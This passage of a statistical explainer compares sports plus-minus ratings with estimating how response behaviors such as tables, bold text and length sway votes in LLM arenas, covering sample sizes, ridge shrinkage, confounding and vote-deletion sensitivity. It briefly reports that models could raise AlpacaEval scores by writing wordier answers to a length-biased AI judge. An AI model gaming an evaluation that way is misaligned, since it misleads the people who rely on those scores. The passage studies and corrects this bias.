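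The last factor is the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor, which rises when behaviors occur together. *A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes the same correction by multiplying a basic sample size by the variance inflation factor. The R² calculation should include the model effects, because if a model nearly always adds a closing summary, its summaries are predictable from its name alone.

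A rating of 0.1 raises the chance of winning an otherwise even battle from 50% to 52.5%. Detecting that effect takes about 3,100 battles if the two responses differ in the behavior every time and nothing else predicts the difference. It takes about 314,000 if they differ in 10% of battles and the other terms predict 90% of the behavior's variation. The responses differ in the behavior in 31,400 of those battles, but these provide only as much separate information about it as the 3,100 battles in the first case.

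| True rating | Win rate in an even battle | Always differs, R² = 0 | Differs in 10%, R² = 0 | Differs in 10%, R² = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 57.4% | 350 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| 0.10 | 52.5% | 3,100 | 31,400 | 314,000 |
| 0.05 | 51.2% | 12,600 | 126,000 | 1.3 million |
| 0.02 | 50.5% | 78,500 | 785,000 | 7.9 million |

Too few battles also make the published effects too large. With 50,000 battles instead of 314,000, the test has about 20% power in the hardest case of the 0.10 row. A positive estimate would have to reach 0.175 to pass, so any that passed would overstate the true rating of 0.10 by at least 75%.

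### When battles are not even

The figure of 31.4 assumes that each response has a 50% chance of winning. A behavior can't change many votes when one model is far better than the other. If one response has a 90% chance of winning, for example, p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the same precision takes 2.8 times as many battles.

Cochran and colleagues suggest evaluating this factor at the average outcome, which investigators can usually guess, but in an arena this underestimates the number of votes needed. If the site assigns models to sides at random, A wins about half of all battles, however lopsided the individual matchups are. Suppose half the battles are even and the rest have a 90% favorite. The average of p(1 − p) is then 0.17 instead of 0.25, which raises the required number of votes by 47%. *The hidden factor* (2022) makes the general point that, for yes-or-no outcomes, the power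 to detect one effect depends on the size of the other effects in the regression. An analyst who already has model strengths can average p(1 − p) over the actual matchups.

### Ties, repeat voters and topics

Arena users can also declare a tie. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, analyzed a public Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes. An early version of their study discarded the ties, about 31% of the votes, which left 39,716. At that rate, 3,100 decisive votes require about 4,500 battles.

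Counting a tie as half a win doesn't recover the lost information. If ties are equally common regardless of the behavior difference, the rating of 0.1 shrinks to 0.07, and about 4,500 battles are still needed. Chatbot Arena's own method gives each battle two rows in the regression, with a decisive vote entered twice and a tie entered once as a win and once as a loss. With 31% ties and near-even battles, software that treats the rows as separate votes will report standard errors about 15% too small.

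Votes by the same person are not fully independent either, because some people like tables and others don't. The usual correction divides the number of votes by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per user and ρ measures how similar the evidence from one user's votes is. If the average rating is 0.1 and individual users' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, ρ is about 0.06 for a behavior that always differs. The required number of decisive votes then rises from 3,100 to about 4,900 if each user votes ten times, and to about 22,600 if each votes a hundred times. With fewer than about 196 users, no number of votes would be enough, because the sample would include too few different tastes.

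Votes on the same prompt are not independent, just as votes from the same user are not. If many battles use one popular prompt that suits a table, they mostly repeat the same evidence about tables. A bootstrap that resamples single votes doesn't account for either kind of dependence, so analysts should resample whole users or whole prompts instead.

Rating a behavior separately in each of ten equal-sized topics takes ten times as many battles overall. Comparing topics takes even more, because the difference between two independent ratings has twice the variance of one. To detect a difference of 0.05 between coding and creative writing, each topic would need about 25,000 battles even for a behavior that always differs. The values of v and R² can also change from topic to topic. *A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* divides data into regions and calculates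 a separate inflation factor for each, but cautions that the approximation suits regions that aren't extremely small.

### What ridge gains and loses on rare behaviors

When there are too few battles, a ridge penalty can reduce the error of a rating. If a behavior differs in 4% of 10,000 battles, independently of everything else, its rating has a standard error of 0.10 without a penalty. A ridge penalty that assumes ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts this to 0.05, but it also shrinks the rating to half of the behavior's effect on average. With the same penalty, a behavior that differs in half of the battles would keep 93% of its effect.

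The table shows the consequences for the rare behavior. Typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes random variation and bias. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the ridge rating's 95% interval, computed with the bootstrap or the Bayesian calculation, contains the true rating.

| True rating | Average ridge rating | Typical error, no penalty | Typical error, ridge | Bootstrap coverage | Bayesian coverage |
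|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 83% | 96% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 48% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 15% | 41% |

Ridge helps when the true rating is below about 0.17. Above that, it adds more error through bias than it removes by steadying the estimate. It can also rank behaviors in the wrong order, because a rare behavior with a true rating of 0.3 gets an average estimate of 0.15, while a common one with a true rating of 0.2 gets about 0.19. Ridge underestimates rare, powerful behaviors most, and a developer would particularly want to know about those.

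The bootstrap fails here because it measures only how much the ridge estimate varies. The penalty pulls the rating toward zero by about the same amount in every resample, so the interval centers on the shrunken value. The interval is also half as wide as it would be without a penalty. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) proves that the bootstrap adds a little bias even with a single predictor. The amount of information varies between resamples, and a drop in information increases the shrinkage more than an equal rise reduces it. The extra bias is negligible in this example, but it would grow if only a handful of battles differed.

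The simulations in *Asymptotic Properties of Lasso+mLS and Lasso+Ridge in Sparse High-dimensional Linear Regression* (2013), which used a lasso penalty, gave even worse results. Nominal 90% intervals taken directly from the bootstrap percentiles could contain the true value of a nonzero coefficient less than 20% of the time. Intervals that reflect the bootstrap results around the original estimate, which partly corrects the bias, could contain it more than 80% of the time.

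Another approach is to remove the bias before calculating the interval. In four simulated settings in *Ridge Regression Revisited* (2020), nominal 95% intervals based on debiased ridge estimates had coverage between 93.6% and 95.9%. In two other settings, the intervals never contained the values implied by the original coefficients. For the rare behavior above, debiasing doubles the ridge rating and its standard error, which goes back to 0.10. *Confidence intervals for intentionally biased estimators* (2025) instead keeps the biased estimate and proposes intervals that avoid undercoverage at the 95% level.

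For a claim about one behavior, it is simplest to report the unpenalized estimate and its interval next to the ridge rating. The interval may be wide, but its width correctly reflects how little information the battles provide about the behavior.

Even a basketball season leaves the ratings of the best-known players very uncertain. *Lecture 5* refits the 2024–25 ridge ratings on 500 resamples of the season's stints. Gilgeous-Alexander ranked first in the original fit but in only 58 of the resamples, and the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1 to about 51 out of 569 players. That interval may still be too narrow, because it comes from bootstrapping ridge estimates.

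### How basketball treats players with few minutes

Basketball analysts have dealt with rarely used players since the first adjusted plus-minus ratings. Rosenbaum pooled everyone who played fewer than 250 minutes over two seasons, which left 420 players with their own ratings. His regression compared each of them with the pooled group, which served as a replacement-level reference. He then shifted the ratings so that the average player was at zero.

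The ratings were still noisy after the cutoff removed the players with the fewest minutes. Six of the surprising names in Rosenbaum's top 20 had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points per 100 possessions. He therefore added a second rating, predicted from game statistics such as steals and rebounds. He weighted the two ratings to minimize each player's standard error, keeping the plus-minus weight between 10% and 90%. *Lecture 4* applies the same 250-minute cutoff to the 2024–25 season and calls the assumption that all the pooled players are equally good "very strong and, frankly, unrealistic".

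Ridge regression can rate everyone, but some analysts still delete the columns of rarely used players. Dummy RAPM, the method of Watts and colleagues, replaces those columns with five yes-or-no columns for each side, which show whether the lineup has exactly one, two, three, four or five of the deleted players. These ten columns have their own ridge penalty.

Watts and colleagues tested the method on 19,589 games from 16 seasons between 2007 and 2025. Within each season, they fitted candidate versions on games from October to December and compared them on games from January and February. Based on this comparison, they removed players who averaged under 10 minutes per appearance and set the penalty on the new columns to 2.2 times the penalty on players. They then refitted the ratings on all games through February and predicted the final margins of games in March and April, using the lineups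 that actually played.

Adding the counts cut the average error by 0.042 points, or 0.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.013 to 0.070. Compared with a regression that kept every player, deleting columns without adding counts made the error 0.015 points larger, while Dummy RAPM made it 0.026 points smaller. Neither difference was statistically significant at the 5% level. The results are good evidence that adding counts is better than leaving gaps in the lineup, but only weak evidence that pooling is better than rating every player with a ridge penalty.

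The coefficients also show how shrinkage affects rare events. Having one rarely used player in the home lineup was associated with a home margin 1.59 points worse per 100 possessions. Having two was associated with a margin only 0.59 points worse, although two weak players should hurt a team more than one. Lineups with two were about an eighth as common as lineups with one, so the ridge penalty probably explains much of the difference. Game situations may also contribute, since coaches often use these lineups when the result is already settled.

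### Pooling rare behaviors

An arena analyst can pool behaviors in the same way. Suppose twenty rare behaviors each differ in 1% of battles and occur independently. Detecting a rating of 0.1 for any one of them would take about 314,000 battles. If the analyst instead counts how many of the twenty each response contains, the difference between the two counts has a variance of about 0.2, and detecting an average rating of 0.1 would take about 15,700 battles.

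But pooling is riskier for behaviors than for players. Coaches give few minutes to players they consider weak, so rarely used players tend to be below average. A behavior can be rare because it is bad, such as answering in the wrong language, or because it is difficult, such as finding a mistake in the user's question. If both kinds went into a single count, their effects could cancel out. It makes more sense to pool behaviors that should affect readers similarly, such as different kinds of factual error, and to choose the groups before looking at the votes.

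The cutoff for pooling should also depend on how much information the battles provide, not just on how often a behavior appears. The product n × v × (1 − R²) gives the number of fully informative battles behind a rating. Detecting a rating of 0.2 takes about 785 of them, so an analyst looking for effects that size could pool all behaviors with fewer and then, like Watts and colleagues, check the choice on later battles. A pooled rating doesn't measure any single behavior in the group, so readers should see which behaviors it covers.

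### When a few votes decide the result

Standard errors estimate how much ratings would vary if an arena collected a new set of votes. Huang and colleagues examined how much a ranking depends on particular votes already collected. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the rating gap between two AI models, deletes the most influential votes and refits the Bradley–Terry model. Refitting confirms that each reversal they report actually occurs, although the search can miss smaller sets of votes whose removal would also reverse the ranking.

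In the Chatbot Arena dataset, deleting two of the 57,477 votes, or 0.003%, made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. In both votes, a GPT-4 version had lost to a much lower-ranked model. GPT-5.1, used as a judge, rated GPT-4's response clearly better both times. Deleting three votes was enough to change which models were in the top five.

| Dataset | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share |
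|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

MT-bench was much sturdier. It has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, which Huang and colleagues consider the likely reason.

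These deletions are a worst case. When the researchers deleted 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes at random, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials, and in every other dataset the leader never changed. The two GPT-4 versions were also nearly tied. When the researchers removed the second-place model's battles, changing the leader took 38 deletions. Counting near-ties as ties does not remove this sensitivity. Arena also publishes ranks that treat models with overlapping bootstrap intervals as tied, and deleting 29 votes changed the set of models in first place there too.

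Behavior ratings are often smaller than the gaps between models, but they aren't necessarily more fragile, because a rating can draw on battles between all the models. For a yes-or-no behavior unrelated to the other terms, deleting about n × v × γ / 2 well-chosen votes brings the rating to zero in near-even battles, where n is the number of votes, v is the share of battles in which the behavior differs, and γ is the rating. With 57,477 votes, a behavior that always differs and has a rating of 0.1 would take about 2,900 deletions. A behavior that differs in 1% of battles and has a rating of 0.05 would take only about 14, and its standard error of 0.08 is already larger than the rating.

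Deleting votes is more informative when a rating barely passes a significance test. If responses with a behavior win 221 of the 400 even battles in which only one response has it, the estimated rating is 0.21 and significant at the 5% level. Deleting three of those wins makes it nonsignificant. Deleting as few votes can also change the order of behaviors with similar ratings.

Huang and colleagues' calculation works for any coefficient in a logistic regression, though they didn't test it on behavior ratings. Checking about 50,000 votes took them less than three minutes on a personal computer. For each rating, analysts could publish the smallest number of votes they find whose deletion reverses its sign, and read those votes to see whether they look like mistakes or real preferences.

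## Adjusting for the opponent, the model and the prompt

More votes make a rating steadier, but they can't correct an unfair comparison. Tables may win often because strong models use them more, because responses with tables faced weak opponents, or because tables appear on prompts that suit the models using them. For a single behavior, the arena regression described earlier becomes

log( p / (1 − p) ) = s(A) − s(B) + β( b(A) − b(B) )

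where b(A) and b(B) are the amounts of the behavior in the two responses. Each part has a counterpart in basketball.

| Part of the regression | What it adjusts for | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| s(A) | Strength of the model that wrote the response | Teammates |
| − s(B) | Strength of the opposing model | Quality of the opposing lineup |
| − b(B) | The same behavior in the opposing response | A similar player on the other side |
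| No term | Anything about the prompt that affects both responses equally | The court, which both teams share |

### The opponent

A behavior's raw win rate depends on how many of the opposing responses also have it. Suppose a behavior has a true rating of 0.4, so a response with it beats an otherwise equal response without it 60% of the time. If half of the opposing responses also have the behavior, responses with it win only 55% of their battles, because they win only half of the battles against each other. If 90% of opposing responses have it, the win rate falls to 51%. A useful behavior can look worthless once every model has adopted it. The regression avoids this by using the difference between the two responses, which is zero when both have the behavior.

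A behavior's win rate also depends on the strength of the opposing models. Suppose model K beats model L 75% of the time and model M is halfway between them in strength. If M faces L three times as often as it faces K, it wins 57% of its battles, and any habit unique to M also appears to win 57% of the time. Subtracting s(B) removes this advantage, because the regression already predicts that M will usually beat L. The opponents' strengths are unknown, so the analyst must estimate them along with the behavior ratings.

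### The model that wrote the response

In basketball, Luguentz Dort's raw plus-minus was higher because he played alongside Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. Similarly, the raw plus-minus for tables can be higher because they appear in a strong model's responses.

Suppose a strong model beats a weak one 75% of the time and tables have no effect on votes. The strong model uses a table in 80% of its responses and the weak model in 20%, independently of each other.

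| Which response has a table | Share of battles | Strong model wins | Response with the table wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the strong model's | 64% | 75% | 75% |
| Only the weak model's | 4% | 75% | 25% |
| Both or neither | 32% | 75% | – |

When only one response has a table, the response with the table wins 72% of the time, because the strong model wrote 16 of every 17 of those responses. A regression without model effects gives tables a rating of 0.95, the log-odds of a 72% win rate. But the strong model wins 75% of the time whether or not it has the table, so a regression with model effects correctly gives log-odds of 1.10 to the gap in strength and 0 to tables.

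The correction depends heavily on the 4% of battles in which the models swap their usual habits. If the strong model always used tables and the weak one never did, every battle would fall in the first row. The 75% win rate could then come from a gap in strength, an effect of tables or any mixture of the two. A ridge penalty would still divide the credit, as it does for inseparable behaviors. With the same light penalty on each of the two model effects and on the table rating, tables would get 0.37, a third of the log-odds.

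The evidence weakens even before the two become inseparable. The last column below shows how many battles between these two models are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true table rating of 0.1 when the regression includes model effects.

| Table use, strong and weak model | Win rate of a lone table with no effect | Rating without model effects | Battles needed to detect 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
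| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0 | 8,400 |
| 80% and 20% | 72% | 0.95 | 13,100 |
| 95% and 5% | 75% | 1.09 | 44,000 |
| 100% and 0% | 75% | 1.10 | No number is enough |

Behavior ratings therefore depend on variation within a model's responses. A third model that sometimes uses tables would make the last row solvable, because comparing its battles with and without tables would show what a table is worth. But this only works if a table is worth the same in every model's responses.

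For the same reason, the regression cannot rate anything that never varies within a model. *DSArena* (2026), a study of data science agents, distinguishes static covariates, which describe a competitor, from dynamic ones, which describe a particular comparison. A model's developer and its average use of tables are static, so the model effect absorbs them, but whether a particular response has a table is dynamic, so the regression can rate it.

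Some qualities vary a lot among responses from the same model. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) had an AI judge score the factual accuracy of responses from 105 models in public Arena data. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in the scores. Some of the remaining 91% is error by the judge, but most models clearly give both good and bad answers.

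Real votes show how much model effects can change a rating. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed French-language battles from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. The joint regression covered 127,092 battles and 116 models. Each figure below is the change in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation.

| Behavior | Without model effects | With model effects |
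|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +29.1% | +11.0% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +32.3% | +16.8% |
| Mean sentence length | +23.7% | +2.3% |

Nearly all of the apparent benefit of long sentences came from differences between models. Models that win often tend to write longer sentences, but a given model gained little when it wrote longer ones than usual. For this reason, *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026), a study of synthetic voices, fits its regression both with and without system strengths. A speech feature can explain only differences within systems when the regression includes system strengths, but it can also explain why one system beats another when they are left out.

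### The prompt

Both responses in a battle answer the same prompt, so anything about the prompt that affects them equally cancels out. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, a prompt's topic alone therefore can't predict which side wins. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses the same property in a dataset where people scored up to four responses to the same prompt on a scale from 1 to 100. Comparing scores within a conversation removes differences between prompts and differences in how generously people score.

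A change in a behavior's value from one prompt to another doesn't cancel. In the French data, code blocks had almost no association with votes overall, at +0.8%, but an exploratory breakdown by task gave +13.1% for coding prompts and −6.1% for writing prompts. An analyst can allow for this by replacing β with β₀ + β₁h, where h describes the prompt. Fradkin and colleagues do so with three scores computed from each prompt's text. By their estimate, if two responses differ only in that one has a table, the one with the table wins 54% of the time when the voter's tastes and the prompt are both average. The estimate rises to 59% when one of the scores is one standard deviation higher and falls to 49% when it is one standard deviation lower.

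Letting the value of a table vary still doesn't explain why a model used one. A model's behaviors depend on the prompt, and the same prompt may also suit that model. This makes the prompt a confounder, something that affects both whether a behavior appears and whether the response wins.

Suppose K and L are equally strong overall. Half of the prompts ask for data, and K wins 75% of those battles. The other half ask for creative writing, and K wins 25%. On data prompts, K uses tables 80% of the time and L 20%. Neither uses tables for creative writing, and tables again have no effect on votes. A regression with one strength per model gives tables a rating of 1.29, compared with 0.95 without model effects, so the usual adjustment makes the error larger here. K's poor creative writing lowers its single estimated strength, and the regression then attributes K's better results on data prompts to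 tables.

Giving each model a separate strength for each kind of prompt brings the rating back to zero. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) does this by including effects for combinations of model and question type in a regression of an AI judge's votes. Each added strength leaves less variation in the data for estimating the ratings.

Broad categories can't cover everything. When someone asks which of three used cars to buy, a model may draw up a table only if it has found the prices. Having the prices helps it win and also leads it to use a table, so tables get credit for the research. Fradkin and colleagues include judged accuracy in their regression, which should remove some of this confounding. But when a second AI judge scored the same responses, it agreed with the first only 58% of the time on which response in a battle was more accurate, or that the two were equal.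 When accuracy is measured with this much noise, the regression credits part of its effect to whatever accompanies accurate answers. Zilinskas and colleagues likewise warn that model effects don't remove differences in correctness, prompt difficulty or conversation history. Experiments that assign the behavior at random avoid the problem.

The person who votes also wrote the prompt, which limits how far a rating applies. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of two groups of raters, one that asks for assistance and judges helpfulness, and another that tries to provoke harmful answers and judges harmlessness. If their prompts don't overlap, the data can't show how either group would judge responses to the other's prompts. A rating for refusals has the same limitation if people who value caution ask different questions from people who dislike refusals.

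### Total and direct effects

A behavior can also affect votes by changing something else about the response. For instance, adding worked examples makes a response longer, and people may prefer longer responses. Length is then a mediator, a step between the behavior and the vote.

Suppose worked examples directly add 0.10 to the log-odds of winning and also make a response 150 words longer, and each extra 100 words adds 0.08. The total effect of worked examples is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.08 = 0.22. If the regression includes length, it gives worked examples a rating of only 0.10 and attributes the other 0.12 to length.

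The two numbers answer different questions:

- Total effect: how much does the chance of winning change if a model adds worked examples and the response grows as a result?
- Direct effect: how much does it change if the model adds worked examples but the length stays the same?

A developer deciding whether to train a model to give more examples usually needs the total effect, but someone who regards a preference for length as a bias may want the direct effect. Using the direct effect to answer the developer's question is over-adjustment, and here it would understate the benefit by more than half.

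Dropping length from the regression doesn't reliably produce the total effect either. A model may write a longer response and include more examples because the question is complicated or because it has a lot of relevant information. Some of the length then results from the examples, and some from causes that also affect the vote. A single length column can't separate the two. On the same French battles, the figure for bold text was +20.4% with only formatting in the regression and +11.0% after Zilinskas and colleagues added length and language. They caution that controlling for length may remove real quality, because a longer answer can be more complete.

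Holding a mediator fixed can make a behavior appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose each worked example adds 100 words but has no effect on the vote, while every hundred words of explanation adds 0.2. The analyst measures total length but not the amount of explanation. At equal length, a response with one more example must have 100 fewer words of explanation. The regression therefore gives length a rating of 0.2 per hundred words and each example a rating of −0.2. A developer who read the −0.2 as the effect of adding an example would remove examples without improving the vote.

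### Length-Controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known use of this reasoning in AI evaluation, from 2024, concerns models instead of behaviors. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge tended to favor long responses, so developers could raise a model's score by making its responses wordier.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, drew a causal diagram of the problem. One arrow runs directly from the model to the judge's preference and stands for the quality of its responses. Another path runs from the model to the length of its responses, and from there to the preference. The difficulty of the instruction also affects the preference. The aim was to estimate the direct arrow and remove the path through length, so the logistic regression has one term for each:

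log-odds of a win = model + length + instruction

The length term is a coefficient times the difference in length between the model's response and the baseline's, scaled so that it levels off when the difference is very large. The instruction term accounts for some models doing better than others on instructions that are hard for the baseline. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated each model's win rate, as if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

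The adjustment made the score much harder to manipulate. When one GPT-4 version was asked to be concise or verbose, its original win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that length influenced the AI judge more than it influenced arena voters, but it doesn't establish that the adjusted score isolates quality. The diagram has no arrow for knowledge that makes a response both longer and better. If a model writes more because it knows more, setting the length term to zero also removes some of the credit for its knowledge.

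Dubois and colleagues also had trouble separating the effect of length from that of the model. They cut GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Poor performance then almost always coincided with short responses. Without a penalty on the length coefficient, the regression attributed the losses to length and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With a light penalty, it attributed more of the losses to the model, and the rate fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the unadjusted figure.

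Behaviors are similarly part of what makes a model strong, so adding them to the regression changes what a model effect means. Fradkin and colleagues found that ten more points on an index of benchmark scores was associated with a model effect 0.25 higher when the regression contained no behaviors, but only 0.11 higher when it included the style and accuracy of the responses. *RSI Arena* (2026), which adjusts its ratings for style, defines a 100-point lead as a 64% chance of winning when the two answers don't differ in style. This measure is sensible for some purposes, but it doesn't show how often the model wins with the style it actually uses.

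### What joint estimation requires

Model strengths are comparable only if a chain of battles links every pair of models. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such chains exist. Behavior ratings don't require them, because even battles within an isolated group of models can help estimate how much including a table changes a response's chance of winning. But they do require pairs of models whose difference in behavior changes from one battle to the next.

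Pairing should also be random, because people who choose a model may do so because it suits their prompt or taste. Model effects can adjust for a model facing many weak opponents, and LMArena's public ranking code also reweights the data to treat models with fewer battles fairly, but neither corrects for users' choices. In the French arena, 72% of decisive votes came from random pairs and 19% from pairs that users selected. Restricting the analysis to random pairs changed the figure for bold text only slightly, from +11.0% to +12.4%, but lowered the figure for length from +8.3% to +5.0%.

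Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena where pairing is only partly random. One response comes from the model the user was already chatting with, and the other from an opponent the platform selects. Scale AI therefore adds a constant and an indicator for the ongoing chat's model to the regression. These terms can adjust for the average advantage a model gets from being familiar, but not for a tendency of people who like long answers to chat with wordy models.

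The regression also assumes that one strength per model can predict its results against every opponent. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes and found that it doesn't fit related models well. When versions of the same model faced each other, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what their strengths implied. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive battles, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

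That difference is 0.19 in log-odds, which would be a large rating for many behaviors. If the bigger model also used more headings, headings could get some of the credit for the unexplained wins. A correction with four to six extra parameters roughly halved the error in the odds between related models and hardly changed the leaderboard order. Bakshi and colleagues didn't test behavior ratings, so a useful check would be to recompute a rating without battles between related models and see whether it changes.

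Sometimes an arena has to add a term because the way it collects votes has changed. The May 12, 2026 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records such a case. Since March, the company had been turning 10% of chats with a single model into battles between two randomly chosen models. When it began counting these votes, it found that they favored the response on the left and models from the same developer as the model that had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

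Selecting the two models at random couldn't prevent either bias. Chance decides which model appears on the left, but the left side still has an advantage. The conversation before the battle isn't random, because the user chose which model to chat with. A model effect can't account for the developer advantage, because the same model has it in some conversations but not others.

Arena added two features to the Bradley–Terry regressions for its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, one for battles that began as direct chats and one for a shared developer. The first works like home advantage in basketball, except that it applies only to these battles. The second could complicate behavior ratings, because models from one developer often format their responses alike and voters may prefer a response that continues the style of the conversation. If they do, a regression without the feature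 would credit the developer's habits with an advantage that depends on the earlier turns. Including the feature could remove part of the effect of consistent formatting. Analysts can add a measure of how closely each response matches the earlier turns and see how much of the developer advantage remains.

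## How well the ratings have performed for athletes

Basketball and hockey analysts have tested plus-minus ratings for well over a decade, and their results suggest what to expect from behavior ratings. Most tests check whether ratings predict later games, stay similar from season to season or match expert opinion. Checking whether ratings divide credit correctly among teammates is much harder, because nobody knows a player's true value.

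### Predicting unseen games

Sill fitted ratings to NBA games played through February 2009 and used them to predict the final margins of games in March and April. For each stint, he added up the ratings of the players on the court and scaled the total by the number of possessions. He then summed over all stints to get the predicted margin. His benchmark predicted that the home team would win every game by 3.61 points, the average home margin.

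| Method | Seasons of data | Typical error (points) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home advantage only | – | 12.58 | 0% |
| Ordinary adjusted plus-minus | 1 | 12.76 | Below 0% |
| Ordinary adjusted plus-minus | 3 | 12.01 | 8.8% |
| Ridge (RAPM) | 1 | 11.54 | 15.9% |
| Ridge (RAPM) | 3 | 11.47 | 16.9% |

With one season of data, ratings from ordinary regression did worse than ignoring the players. This fits a warning on the site 82games that even a full NBA season is too small a sample to remove the noise. Ridge regression with one season of data did better than ordinary regression with three.

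With three seasons of data, the penalty nearly doubles the variance explained, which Sill describes as nearly doubling accuracy. The improvement is about half a point per game. Most of the variation in margins remains unexplained, even though Sill used the lineups that actually played, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance.

The penalty also changed some players' rankings substantially. In the one-season ratings, Steve Blake rose from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd and Delonte West from the 38th to the 87th. The lower prediction error supports the ridge ratings as a whole, but it doesn't show that either player's new rating is more accurate.

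### Why good predictions can hide wrong credit

Sill's predicted margin for a game depends only on each player's rating and how many possessions he played, not on who shared the court with whom. If two teammates play the same number of possessions, swapping their ratings doesn't change the prediction.

Suppose two teammates each play 70 of the 100 possessions in every game. The first adds 6 points per 100 possessions and the second adds nothing. The table compares their true values with two sets of wrong ratings.

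| Ratings of first and second player | Predicted contribution per game | Predicted change if an average player replaces the first |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 0 (true) | +4.2 | −4.2 |
| 3 and 3 | +4.2 | −2.1 |
| 0 and 6 | +4.2 | 0 |

All three sets of ratings predict the team's results equally well until the first player leaves. A club that trusted the last set would expect to do no worse after selling its best player.

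Sill's test period began just after the usual trading deadline, so some players had probably changed teams, but his error figures combine all the games. A stricter test of whether the ratings credit the right players would use only games played after a trade or an injury had separated regular teammates.

A simulation could directly test how well the ratings assign credit, because the analyst would choose the players' true values in advance. Sill didn't know the true values, but a short calculation shows how his penalty affects ratings in a simple case. Two teammates, again worth 6 and 0, each play 4,000 possessions in a season, and the analyst knows that all the other players are exactly average. With Sill's one-season λ of 2,000, the teammates' expected ratings depend on how often they play together.

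| Share of possessions played together | First player (true 6) | Second player (true 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0% | 4.0 | 0.0 |

At 90%, the second player gets about 40% of the credit even though he contributes nothing. Real ratings are harder to estimate because the analyst has to estimate everyone else's value at the same time.

Jacobs logged 435,760 possessions from recordings of 2,179 NBA games played from 1984–85 to 1995–96, before the league recorded lineups. In the 1991–92 season, Michael Jordan and Scottie Pippen shared more than 90% of their stints, so the data show clearly that Chicago was very good with both men on the court but contain little evidence about how much each contributed. Jordan's rating for that season was +8.9 points per 100 possessions, with a 95% interval from +0.4 to +17.3. Pippen's interval ran from −5.8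 to +11.0.

Jacobs proposes checking the ratings by averaging those of each team's players, weighted by possessions, and comparing the average with the team's scoring margin. This check has the same weakness as Sill's test, because moving credit between two teammates who played the same number of possessions leaves the average unchanged.

Jacobs also compares projected and actual wins. The projections assume that a team won the same share of its unrecorded games as of its recorded ones, and they don't use player ratings. For Utah, with 12% of games recorded, the projection was about 200 wins too low over twelve seasons. Jacobs suspects that the surviving recordings include too many games against strong opponents.

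### Stability from year to year

A rating that measures a lasting skill should be similar in consecutive seasons. Macdonald compared the year-to-year correlations of ordinary and ridge ratings in hockey. Ridge ratings based on goals were more consistent than ordinary ones for offense at even strength and on power plays, but not for defense while short-handed. Even-strength ratings were generally the most consistent, as Macdonald expected, because players spend far more time at even strength.

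Higher correlations are good evidence that the penalty reduces noise, but two players who play together for several years can receive the same wrong shares of credit every season.

Another problem with stability checks is that the datasets they compare can overlap. Jordan's rating was +8.86 both in 1991–92 and in the twelve seasons combined, which Jacobs considers strong evidence of robustness. But the combined data include the 1991–92 games, so the two results aren't independent. Some of Jordan's teammates had ratings that differed much more between the two. Bill Cartwright was rated exactly average in 1991–92 but −2.35 over the whole period, 997th of 1,012 players. John Paxson was rated −2.10 in the single season and −0.61 overall.

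Analysts can also make ratings steadier by choosing an outcome that occurs more often. Hockey teams take about ten shots for every goal. When Macdonald used shots instead of goals, the standard error of Alex Ovechkin's even-strength offensive rating fell from 0.18 to 0.07 goals per 60 minutes. Year-to-year correlations also rose.

Ratings based on shots measure something different from ratings based on goals. Andrei Markov, a Montreal defenseman, was worth 13 goals per season in the regression on goals and −3 in the regression on shots. An arena analyst who replaced votes with a more frequent signal, such as whether the user continues the conversation, would also get more data but measure something different.

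### Agreement with reputation

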